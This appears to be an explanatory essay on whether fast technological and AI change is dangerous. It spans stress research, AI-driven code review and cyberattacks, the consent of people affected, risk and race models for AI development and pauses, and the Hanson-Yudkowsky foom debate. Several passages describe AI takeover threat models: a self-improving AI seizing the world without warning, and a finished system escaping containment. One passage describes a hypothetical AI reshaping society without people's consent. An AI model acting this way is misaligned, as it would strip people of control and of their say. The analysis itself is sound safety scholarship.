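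Alvin Toffler gave the idea a popular name in his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), using the term for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He modelled it on culture shock, although travellers can escape culture shock by going home. Toffler thought the rate of change had effects of its own, whether the changes were good or bad, so his argument about speed concerns its effects on people's minds.

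Part of Toffler's evidence was a scale published in 1967 by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. It assigns points to events that force people to readjust, such as 100 for the death of a spouse and 50 for getting married. People with high totals tended to fall ill more often. The scale counts welcome and unwelcome events alike, which fits Toffler's theory. But when Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated the two in 1975, they found that distress was associated with undesirable events and had little to do with desirable ones. This counts against the idea that change is harmful whatever its content. It doesn't rule out harm from a whole society changing at once, because someone who marries, moves house and starts a new job can still rely on schools, shops and courts that work as they did last year.

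Eastern Europe in the 1990s comes closer to a test, because many countries moved from state to private ownership and some did it much faster than others. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee reported in *The Lancet* that rapid mass privatisation was associated with a rise of about 13% in the death rate of working-age men. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach re-examined the question and found that the link disappeared under reasonable changes to the method, such as giving the policy time to take effect. The countries that privatised fastest also differed from the others in other ways. The best-known evidence that rapid change kills people is therefore in dispute. Research on stress also suggests that the kind of change people go through matters more than the amount.

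### More's brakes

Institutions won't have to keep up with extraordinary change if the world resists it strongly enough. Max More, who attacked Joy's essay in 2000, argues in two 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*, that economic, organisational and psychological factors slow new technology whatever laboratories achieve. Companies have old equipment and old ways of making money, countries regulate differently, and employees distrust systems they don't understand. For example, software for sharing sales leads is useless if sales staff won't trust their colleagues with the leads.

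More had held this view since 1998, when he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He defended it again in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He thought that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people. *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to his 1998 comments, relies on the feedback loop of self-improvement. That argument may be right about the AI, but most of the limits More described are in the world around it.

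History largely supports More's view. A reader commenting on More's August 2025 essay noted that US productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Annual growth fell from about 2.1% to 1.7%, even though the later period included the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. More appears to have replied, agreeing that there was no sign yet of AI speeding up growth.

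But people had to install all these technologies and learn to use them. In 1998 More allowed that physical change could be quick if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. The robot factories in Forethought's industrial explosion scenario are that sort of exception. So the disagreement is largely about how long machines will need human labor and permission.

Brakes also help only if they slow the right things. A criminal can use a new system without the testing, staff training and legal review that a hospital needs. Parliaments are subject to every brake on More's list. If inertia slows the people who write the rules more than the people they regulate, it widens the gap that Finney called social shear.

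AI could help institutions speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI systems that check claims as people make them, forecast the effects of laws and find deals that human negotiators would miss. They also report an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. So AI can also help people change their minds faster, though the same ability would be useful to somebody spreading a conspiracy theory. Governments also have to be able to use these tools, and when their paper came out in March 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models.

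### Twice the code, half the attention

Software companies have already had to check work that suddenly arrives much faster. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of one medium-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally read before it goes in.

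*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. By this estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so this comparison can't show whether AI caused it.

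The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

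The percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests before, there were roughly 310 afterwards, so the number that no human reviewed went from

100 × 11% = 11

to

310 × 32% ≈ 99

People reviewed more code than ever, about 211 pull requests compared with 89, and the pile that nobody reviewed still grew ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures would miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes impossible to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI, so other companies may see smaller gains.

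The study supports the speed argument's premise that output can outpace human checking within months, but it doesn't show that this did any harm. It is also mixed evidence for More. The company took ten months to reach its target, and the gain was about 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12% in older ones, where it might have been due to chance. Old systems do slow change. But human review slowed it too, and the company relaxed that review when it got in the way.

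People don't have to read everything to catch common mistakes. If 1% of changes contain the same kind of fault, and a reviewer who sees the fault will recognise it, then checking 300 changes at random gives a good chance of finding it:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of changes people must sample to estimate how many are bad is practically the same for ten thousand changes or ten million, so a fixed number of inspectors can monitor a growing amount of work. Sampling fails when a single bad change is enough to cause a disaster, because people who read 300 changes out of ten million will almost certainly miss it.

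The alternative is to let machines do the checking. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects that in the long run AI systems will review papers that AI systems wrote, because one author can now produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

AI reviews of papers are already fairly good. The organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, tried them alongside human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, while 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* group of journals. Of the points only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

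The same study found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Similar reviewers are likely to have similar blind spots. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a serious error. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If they always miss the same errors, the chance is still 40%, and adding more or faster reviewers doesn't lower it. Real AI reviewers are somewhere in between, and mixing them with human reviewers is a sensible way to reduce that risk.

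### Racing attackers

Reviewers and programmers share a goal, but in computer security, attackers are working against the defenders. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

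By 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. The phrase "marked rise" gives no figure, and some of the rise could come from victims getting better at noticing AI. A week later the NCSC was more alarmed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers may therefore soon become more skilled as well as faster.

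Faster defence doesn't necessarily cancel out faster attack. Suppose attackers need 10 days to turn news of a flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 14 days to test and install the patch, so it is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the hospital's to 7, both are much faster, but the hospital is exposed for 6 days. The hospital's time shrinks less because staff still have to check that the patch won't break anything, while an attacker loses little if an attack crashes the hospital's server. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) makes the general point that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

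If news of the flaw leaks a week before the patch is ready, the faster attackers will have a working attack six days before anybody can start installing the patch, and the hospital will be exposed for 13 days instead of 6.

Some organisations could protect themselves in the meantime by going offline. A news website might manage offline for a day or two, but a hospital or power company would find that much harder.

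NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. This supports the weaker claim that speed makes bad intentions more dangerous, not the strict speed argument. That danger would remain even if one AI were perfectly aligned, as long as criminals had fast systems of their own.

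### Too fast to refuse

Suppose an aligned AI cures most diseases, triples everyone's income and reorganises nearly every workplace within eighteen months, before anyone has time to understand the changes, let alone refuse them. Five years later, people are healthier and say they are happier. Has the AI wronged anybody?

The best argument that rapid technological change is dangerous in itself comes from medicine. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a competent adult without asking has wronged the patient, even if the operation succeeds completely, because the decision belonged to the patient. An AI that reshapes somebody's job, town and family life makes many decisions that belong to that person.

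Surgeons may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would die while they waited. They may give only the treatment that can't wait, and they can't use this excuse if they knocked the patient out themselves. The same limits apply to an AI that says it didn't ask permission because people were dying and there was no time. People who build a very fast AI can't then plead that events moved too quickly for a vote, because they created the emergency.

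On the other side, nobody has ever had a personal veto over social change. Engineers built the railways without asking every villager. If one person's refusal were enough to stop a cure, nobody could ever introduce one. Waiting also harms people without their consent. About 60 million people die each year, and if the AI's cures could save a fifth of them, 24 million people would die during two years of public consultation who could have been saved.

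That reply is powerful for cures, but people can take or refuse a pill, so the AI can offer it at once. Consent is harder for changes that nobody can opt out of, like the end of a whole profession. Slow change never gave people a veto over those either, but it did give them time to fight. Landowners petitioned Parliament against the railways, workers went on strike, and towns bargained for a station or for compensation. Even the people who lost had a chance to win, and they often got better terms by trying. They would lose most of that chance if the change were over in eighteen months.

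Sweden's switch to driving on the right shows that a change can happen very fast without outpacing human oversight. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters rejected the switch. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and early one morning in September 1967 the whole country changed sides. A gradual switch would have been dangerous. Some opponents may have felt wronged when Parliament overruled the referendum, but they couldn't complain that the change was rushed, because they had had twelve years to argue and four to prepare, with elections in between. An AI that cared about consent could likewise give people time to decide before it acted quickly.

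This works much better for traffic than for a century of change compressed into a much shorter time. Swedes knew what driving on the right would involve, but voters in 1925 could not have given meaningful permission for the next hundred years of change. A vote to let the AI do whatever it thinks best would similarly approve changes without knowing what they would be.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve isn't a reliable substitute, because people get used to what they can't change. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an intelligence explosion to produce technology that can shape people's preferences. An AI with such technology could get people to approve of almost anything.

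Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go will find nothing wrong with the healthy, happy world of five years later, but anyone who thinks people are entitled to a say will add a drawback to *A* even if everybody is better off. This drawback will be greatest for changes people can neither avoid nor undo.

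## Does going slower lower the total risk?

When Leitl asked for delay in 2001, Yudkowsky told him to show how it would make people safer. Hanson later took up the general question in *Tiptoe Or Dash To Future?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. As a new physics student, he had worked out that walking through rain as fast as possible gets the least water on your front over a fixed distance. In a minefield, walking slowly is safer because the extra time to look lowers your chance of stepping on a mine. Hanson thought humanity was crossing dangerous ground on the way to becoming too advanced and widespread to wipe out. He asked whether a world economy growing at 4% a year would do better at 2% or 8%.

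Hanson considered three factors. People might run out of the resources that today's technology needs before they reach technology that needs different ones, which favours speed. "Crazy outbreaks", such as a madman taking over a government, also favour speed, because a quicker crossing leaves less time for them. Faster growth might cause more outbreaks a year, but speed still helps if doubling the growth rate less than doubles the rate of outbreaks. The third factor, "pundit foresight", favours going slowly. A limited number of thoughtful people can work out what a new technology will do, and they can give each technology more thought if fewer arrive each year. Hanson guessed that faster was better but called the question open.

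His rule about doubling applies to any danger. Let v be the speed of progress, and suppose the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per year while none has happened yet, is proportional to v^b. Crossing a stretch of progress of length D takes D/v years, so

total hazard ∝ v^b × D/v = D × v^(b − 1)

Going faster therefore lowers the total hazard only if b is below 1. If b is 0, the danger per year is the same at any speed, so going twice as fast halves the total. If b is 1, speed makes no difference, and if b is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total. The probability of catastrophe for a total hazard H is 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small.

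The value of b would be close to 2 if, for example, technologies caused trouble in pairs, by interacting before anyone understood either of them. If 100 new technologies arrive at 10 a year, each year has 45 possible pairs, for a total of 450 over ten years. If the same 100 technologies arrive at 20 a year, each year has 190 possible pairs, for a total of 950 over five years, which is more than twice as many chances for a bad combination.

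### Dangers of waiting and dangers of moving

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the danger of being in a situation, which he called a state risk, from the danger of leaving it, a step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. The philosopher Toby Ord's term for step risk, "transition risk", is clearer, and *a simple model of agi deployment risk* also uses it.

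A state risk that doesn't depend on speed has b = 0, and a transition risk that is the same for every step has b = 1. Neither is a reason to slow down. The speed argument works only if the transition risk of each step is higher when people take the step faster.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The world has 100 units of progress to get through at v units a year. State risk is 0.002 a year, and transition risk is 0.001 × v per unit. The total is

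100 × 0.002/v + 100 × 0.001 × v = 0.2/v + 0.1v

| Speed (units a year) | State risk | Transition risk | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.283 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 36% |

The best speed is √(0.002/0.001), or about 1.41, where the two risks are equal. Worlds moving at 4 and at 0.5 face the same total risk, but the faster one should slow down a great deal and the slower one should speed up. The length of the journey doesn't affect the best speed. If state risk were four times as high, the best speed would double.

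Estimates from the fossil and geological record put the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. The state risk of 0.002 in the example is about 1,700 times that limit, so nearly all of it would have to come from things people have made, such as nuclear weapons.

Bostrom thought the state risk of waiting was low compared with the transition risk of AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the online reading guide to his book. The guide also reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that we see no sign of other civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. Hostile AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because it would itself spread visibly. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably something else, perhaps something that strikes before AI arrives, which would make waiting more dangerous than Bostrom assumed. The argument is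 clever but weak as evidence, because the obstacle may well be behind us and could be the origin of life.

State risk also includes losing the ability to progress at all. *Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 LessWrong post, gives the example of China, whose ocean-going fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century but had vanished by the sixteenth, for political reasons that historians still dispute. Europe kept progressing, but if a global civilisation stalled, there would be nobody outside it to take over. Commenters replied that this was an empirical question, and some doubted that anyone could quantify it.

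### Outrunning danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most careful case for speed. In its first model, the danger each year depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through every level once, so the total risk is the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Going faster cuts those years and so lowers the total, even if the next few levels are the most dangerous. If technology never makes the world safe enough, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, so a temporary burst of speed can't raise the long-run risk.

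Halting technological progress is the worst policy in this model, because any constant risk of catastrophe eventually leads to one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would end in nuclear war.

This result requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what happens if it doesn't, using a danger that is the product of a technology term and a safety term. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while the safety term shrinks the danger as (1 + t)^−2 however fast technology moves. With k = 0.5, the total hazard is

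∫ (1 + t)^−1.5 dt = 2

so humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. With k = 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. This is close to what Finney and Leitl feared. If protection depends on laws, trust or training that develop at a human pace, faster technology can be fatal in a model that otherwise favours speed.

In their second model, people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Danger therefore first rises with technology and then falls. In a simulated example, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year advance in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for skipping a decade of danger, although it would mean an enormous number of lives if the future is long.

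People also take risks for reasons that wealth doesn't remove. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of this line of research, one commenter pointed out that a country afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and competition between AI companies makes that a practical concern.

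They treat transition risk separately and get Hanson's rule. Without policy, speeding up lowers the total if the exponent on speed is below 1, raises it if the exponent is above 1, and otherwise has no effect. Good policy can raise this limit to

1 + β/(γ − 1)

once society has started paying for safety. Here β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces danger, and γ how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the danger by 27% (β = 3), and γ is 2, which is in the range economists commonly use, the limit is 4. A brief burst of speed would then lower the total even with b = 2.

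That would be a strong reply to the speed argument, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect. They assume that one safety measure can protect against every experiment under way. Testing wastewater for new diseases works like that, but safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Hanson's pundits don't fit the assumption either, because they can't study two technologies in a week as thoroughly as they could study one.

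Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a later version that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes their further point that the safest rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The newsletter concludes that people outrun risk rather than reduce it by waiting. That doesn't follow, because in the example above the safest speed is 1.41, and a world moving at 4 would be much safer if it slowed down.

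### Time for safety research

The growth models cover all technology over centuries. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has applied similar ideas to the year or two in which AI might become superhuman. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outdoes human scientists in every field. The monthly hazard along the way is

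hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of the current model, k is the transition risk per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise as the AI becomes more capable. But k doesn't depend on the speed of progress, so going slower can lower the total risk only through S. Gan finds that without safety learning, delay only raises the total risk.

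In this model, delay therefore helps only because it gives safety research more time. Gan assumes that S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research multiplies all later danger by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. This answers Yudkowsky's demand by showing that delay makes people safer if researchers use the time to find safety methods that still work on stronger models, and if they find them faster than the danger of waiting builds up.

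Safety research also competes for computing power with serving customers and making AI more capable. At full speed, a company puts 5% of its computing power into safety, 50% into capability and 45% into customers. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Quadrupling that share to 20% therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

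Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to keep the danger below about 1% a month and to delay progress by no more than a year, since a rival might catch up in that time. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if every chip is used for safety research, which adds up to at least 17 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so the plan could fit into 30 months, but only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

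The best schedule Gan describes is to learn first and build afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use many of the rest for safety. The hardware overhang objection to pauses is that, if nobody held the company to that schedule, it could put half of its chips into capability again and move through each level twice as fast.

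One such schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is only about 0.7 times as productive as in Gan's baseline. Customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI services over five years. That includes everything they would have gained in the first two years, a loss that would be very hard for a company to accept.

These figures depend on their inputs. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is much higher than the median probabilities of 5% to 10% that surveys of AI researchers report for an outcome this bad. Gan also repeats some of the calculations with 25%. The catastrophe in these papers is loss of control over misaligned AI, so any benefit from delay in their calculations comes from lowering *p* or *M*. Delay may also reduce *A*, the harm from an aligned system, but the papers don't measure that.

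### Why each developer goes too fast

Even if everybody agreed on the best speed, each developer would have a reason to exceed it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

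Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e is how much it minds losing. The leading team is ahead by Δ in skill, and everybody can see this. If the leader takes care s, the second team can overtake it by taking slightly less care than s − Δ. It would rather do that than lose if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a care level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), it takes care of only 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. If they mind losing half as much, the figure is 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely careful.

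Nobody in this scenario wants a disaster, and the winning team knows how dangerous its AI is. It takes the risk because otherwise a more reckless team would overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's abilities, so openness may not make a race safer.

Gan's race has three companies, which share the danger of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each one counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and a month's head start improves its odds of winning. It will accept another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

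0.0075 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083

The first number arises because the companies are impatient and ignore two thirds of the danger, and the second arises because they are competing for the prize. If one rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because none of them would fall behind the others.

| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
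| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

The third row would nearly halt work on making AI more capable, leaving it only 0.06% of computing power. A foreign rival could overtake the companies long before the 69 months were up. The last row is more realistic, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the risk in place. The table does not prove that commercial prizes cause the race. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose the 18-month pace, so the model only shows what follows if those prizes are why they hurry.

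One company can't do much alone. If it cuts its research to the level the common rule sets, its two rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Requiring every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety lowers the risk to only 54%, because the companies respond by racing harder. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety work would leave a risk of 4%.

That is why Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have little effect on speed. The accord, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

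Gan also finds that the race would end if every company immediately published all its discoveries about capability. Nobody could get ahead, and each company would have to take into account all the danger its research added. This is consistent with the 2016 result, because the teams in that model can see one another's progress but can't use it. Publishing all discoveries would also give them to foreign rivals and criminals, whom Gan's model leaves out.

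### Changing the order of inventions

A government can set different speeds for different technologies. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect people. Nielsen writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that interest in the idea has grown recently because of synthetic biology and superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had wanted Friendly AI to be developed before nanotechnology for a similar reason.

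Suppose people will learn to make a deadly new virus in 10 years and will have a defence against it in 20, and that each year in between carries a hazard of 0.02. The total hazard is 0.20. Slowing all technology to half speed moves the dates to 20 and 40 years and doubles the total to 0.40, while doubling the speed halves it to 0.10. The gap between the two dates matters more than the overall pace, since bringing only the defence forward by ten years, or delaying only the virus by ten years, removes the danger altogether. If people learn to make the virus in 5 years but the defence still takes 20, because hospitals have to train staff and win people's trust, the total rises to 0.30.

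It is hard to know which technologies would reduce the risk. Leitl wanted uploads before AI, and Bostrom later examined a similar plan. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought that research on copying brains might lead instead to AI that uses some of the brain's methods but lacks the human values that made uploads attractive. Even if uploads came first, the world might have to go through a second dangerous transition when ordinary AI arrived. He concluded that uploads would probably make the first transition safer but might not lower the total risk of both.

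In AI companies, changing the order mostly means giving safety research more chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking these chips from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking them from customers, with more of the effort early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any level of AI. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The best plan Gan tested that also slowed capability research cut the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services.

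This is good news for people who want safety without delay, but the plan depends on the company keeping to its old pace, and the racing model suggests it would speed up. Inspectors would also have trouble telling safety research from capability research, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

### When would a pause help?

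Pausing is a different policy from slowing down. In the invented example with 100 units of progress, a ten-year pause adds 0.02 to the total hazard. Unless something improves during the pause, it has no benefit, because the world still has to make the same progress at the same speed afterwards. If people then hurry to make up the lost time, each step also becomes more dangerous.

| What the model assumes | What a pause does | What decides whether it helps |
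|---|---|---|
| Danger depends only on the level of technology | Adds danger, and makes catastrophe certain if permanent | State risk at the level where people stop |
| Each step is dangerous, at any speed | Postpones the danger, or avoids the rest of it if permanent | Whether the pause ever ends |
| Steps are more dangerous in a hurry | Helps only if people go more slowly afterwards | How fast danger rises with speed (b) |
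| Safety research lowers later danger | Trades more time at risk for safer steps later | How much protection a month of research buys |
| Developers race | Does little if one stops alone, much more if all stop | Whether rivals stop too |

When safety research continues during a pause, the timing of the pause matters a great deal. The figures below, derived from Gan's baseline numbers, are for a one-month pause after which development resumes on its old schedule.

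| When the pause begins | Hazard it adds | Later hazard it removes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the takeoff | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| Halfway in capability, about month 15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Just before the end | 0.57 | almost none |

An early pause adds little risk because the AI is still fairly weak, and nearly all the danger that safety research could reduce still lies ahead. The pause would be worthwhile even if that research were only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. If the company paused just before the end instead, it would have to keep an extremely dangerous system during the pause, with hardly any steps left to make safer.

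In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary ageing and disease. His advice is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach.

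Bostrom is answering a different question, because he counts only people who are alive now. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future. But this can't be the main reason he differs from Gan about when to pause. About 0.7% of people die each year, so even if superintelligence would end all those deaths, a month's delay would add only about 0.0006 to the average person's risk of dying. In Gan's model, an early month's pause reduces risk by nearly 200 times that amount. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who rejects Bostrom's case for speed in *full speed ahead*, is 58 and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65.

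Gan and Bostrom differ more about when a powerful model is dangerous. Gan assumes that it is dangerous for as long as a company has it in use, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, when people could study the finished system while it does little in the world. If they can contain it, that is an excellent time to pause, because they can test the system itself instead of guessing from weaker models. If the system can escape, or thieves can steal it, Gan's table is the better guide.

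A simple rule covers both cases. A short pause lowers the total if

protection gained per month × danger still ahead > state risk per month

Nobody has measured any of the three. Gan points out that this includes the productivity of safety research, which the plans for slowing AI depend on. Gan chose the figure of 0.086 a month to match a guess, so it isn't evidence. With that figure, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's guess for the effect of strict safety rules.

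Companies could start by measuring how quickly the rate of serious lapses in a model of fixed ability falls with each month of safety work, then checking whether the same methods still work on a stronger model. A rate that halved every few months and stayed down would support a pause, while one that rose again with every new model would suggest that extra time does little to lower the risk. It would still be uncertain how well the lapses that testers can count predict a loss of control, which has never happened.

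## How did the argument enter the debate over fast and slow takeoff?

In 2001 Leitl and Yudkowsky both expected the passage to superhuman AI to be very quick, but disagreed about whether that was bad. By 2008 the main argument was about whether it would be quick. Yudkowsky debated this with Hanson in a long series of blog posts late that year, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collected the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the live debate. "Foom" was slang for an AI improving itself at explosive speed. People still cared about the danger, but they increasingly treated it as a consequence of how fast they expected the change to be.

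### A brain in a basement

As Hanson summarised the view he was arguing against, somebody makes a fairly stupid AI that can improve its own basic design, which people can't do with their brains. It improves slowly at first and attracts no attention. Then, in less than a week, it goes from far below human ability to far above it, and it can take over the world without warning. Nobody can control it after that, so the only sensible plan is to build such an AI first and make sure of its goals.

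Hanson accepted that the plan made sense if the rest was true and nobody could stop every other project. He most doubted the growth rate, at which ability might double in an hour. He thought the growth rate was the key issue because other teams couldn't react that quickly.

A little arithmetic shows why the rate matters so much. If two projects improve along the same exponential curve and one is ahead by a time L, then

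leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(L/T)

where T is how long ability takes to double. If T is 30 days, a lead of 30 days makes the leader twice as capable. If T is one day, the same lead makes it about a billion times as capable. A fast takeoff can turn an ordinary head start into total dominance.

Hanson thought history favoured the followers, because leaders' advantage had shrunk with each of three great accelerations in growth. These came with the first humans (perhaps because of language), with farming and with industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farmers took over only about half the territory, and elsewhere their neighbours copied and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something by industrialising early but did not take over the world. Hanson attributed the shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily than before.

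He also pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. The team lost most of its funding a few years later.

Yudkowsky preferred to compare humans with chimpanzees. Human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same parts, yet chimpanzees play no real role in the economy, so he thought one or two insights into the design of minds might let an AI overtake everyone else. Hanson replied that a mind's power comes mostly from a great deal of specific knowledge and skills, just as a city's power comes mostly from what its people do and only slightly from its street plan. He gave the basement scenario a small chance and was glad that someone was working on it.

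They also disagreed about what would make a runaway leader dangerous. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as secrecy and early advantages that build on themselves. He advised anyone worried about the winner's "friendliness" to work on narrowing that gap. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than any other and still be Friendly, as long as it didn't kill people or order them about. As in his dispute with Leitl, he thought the danger depended on the mind's goals.

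Hanson had a better argument about how others would react to a project that planned for its AI to take over the world. He said such a project had in effect made "a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky found this unfair, since his project had not attacked anyone and he cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson replied that if AIs could not take over easily, projects that announced such plans might still provoke serious conflict.

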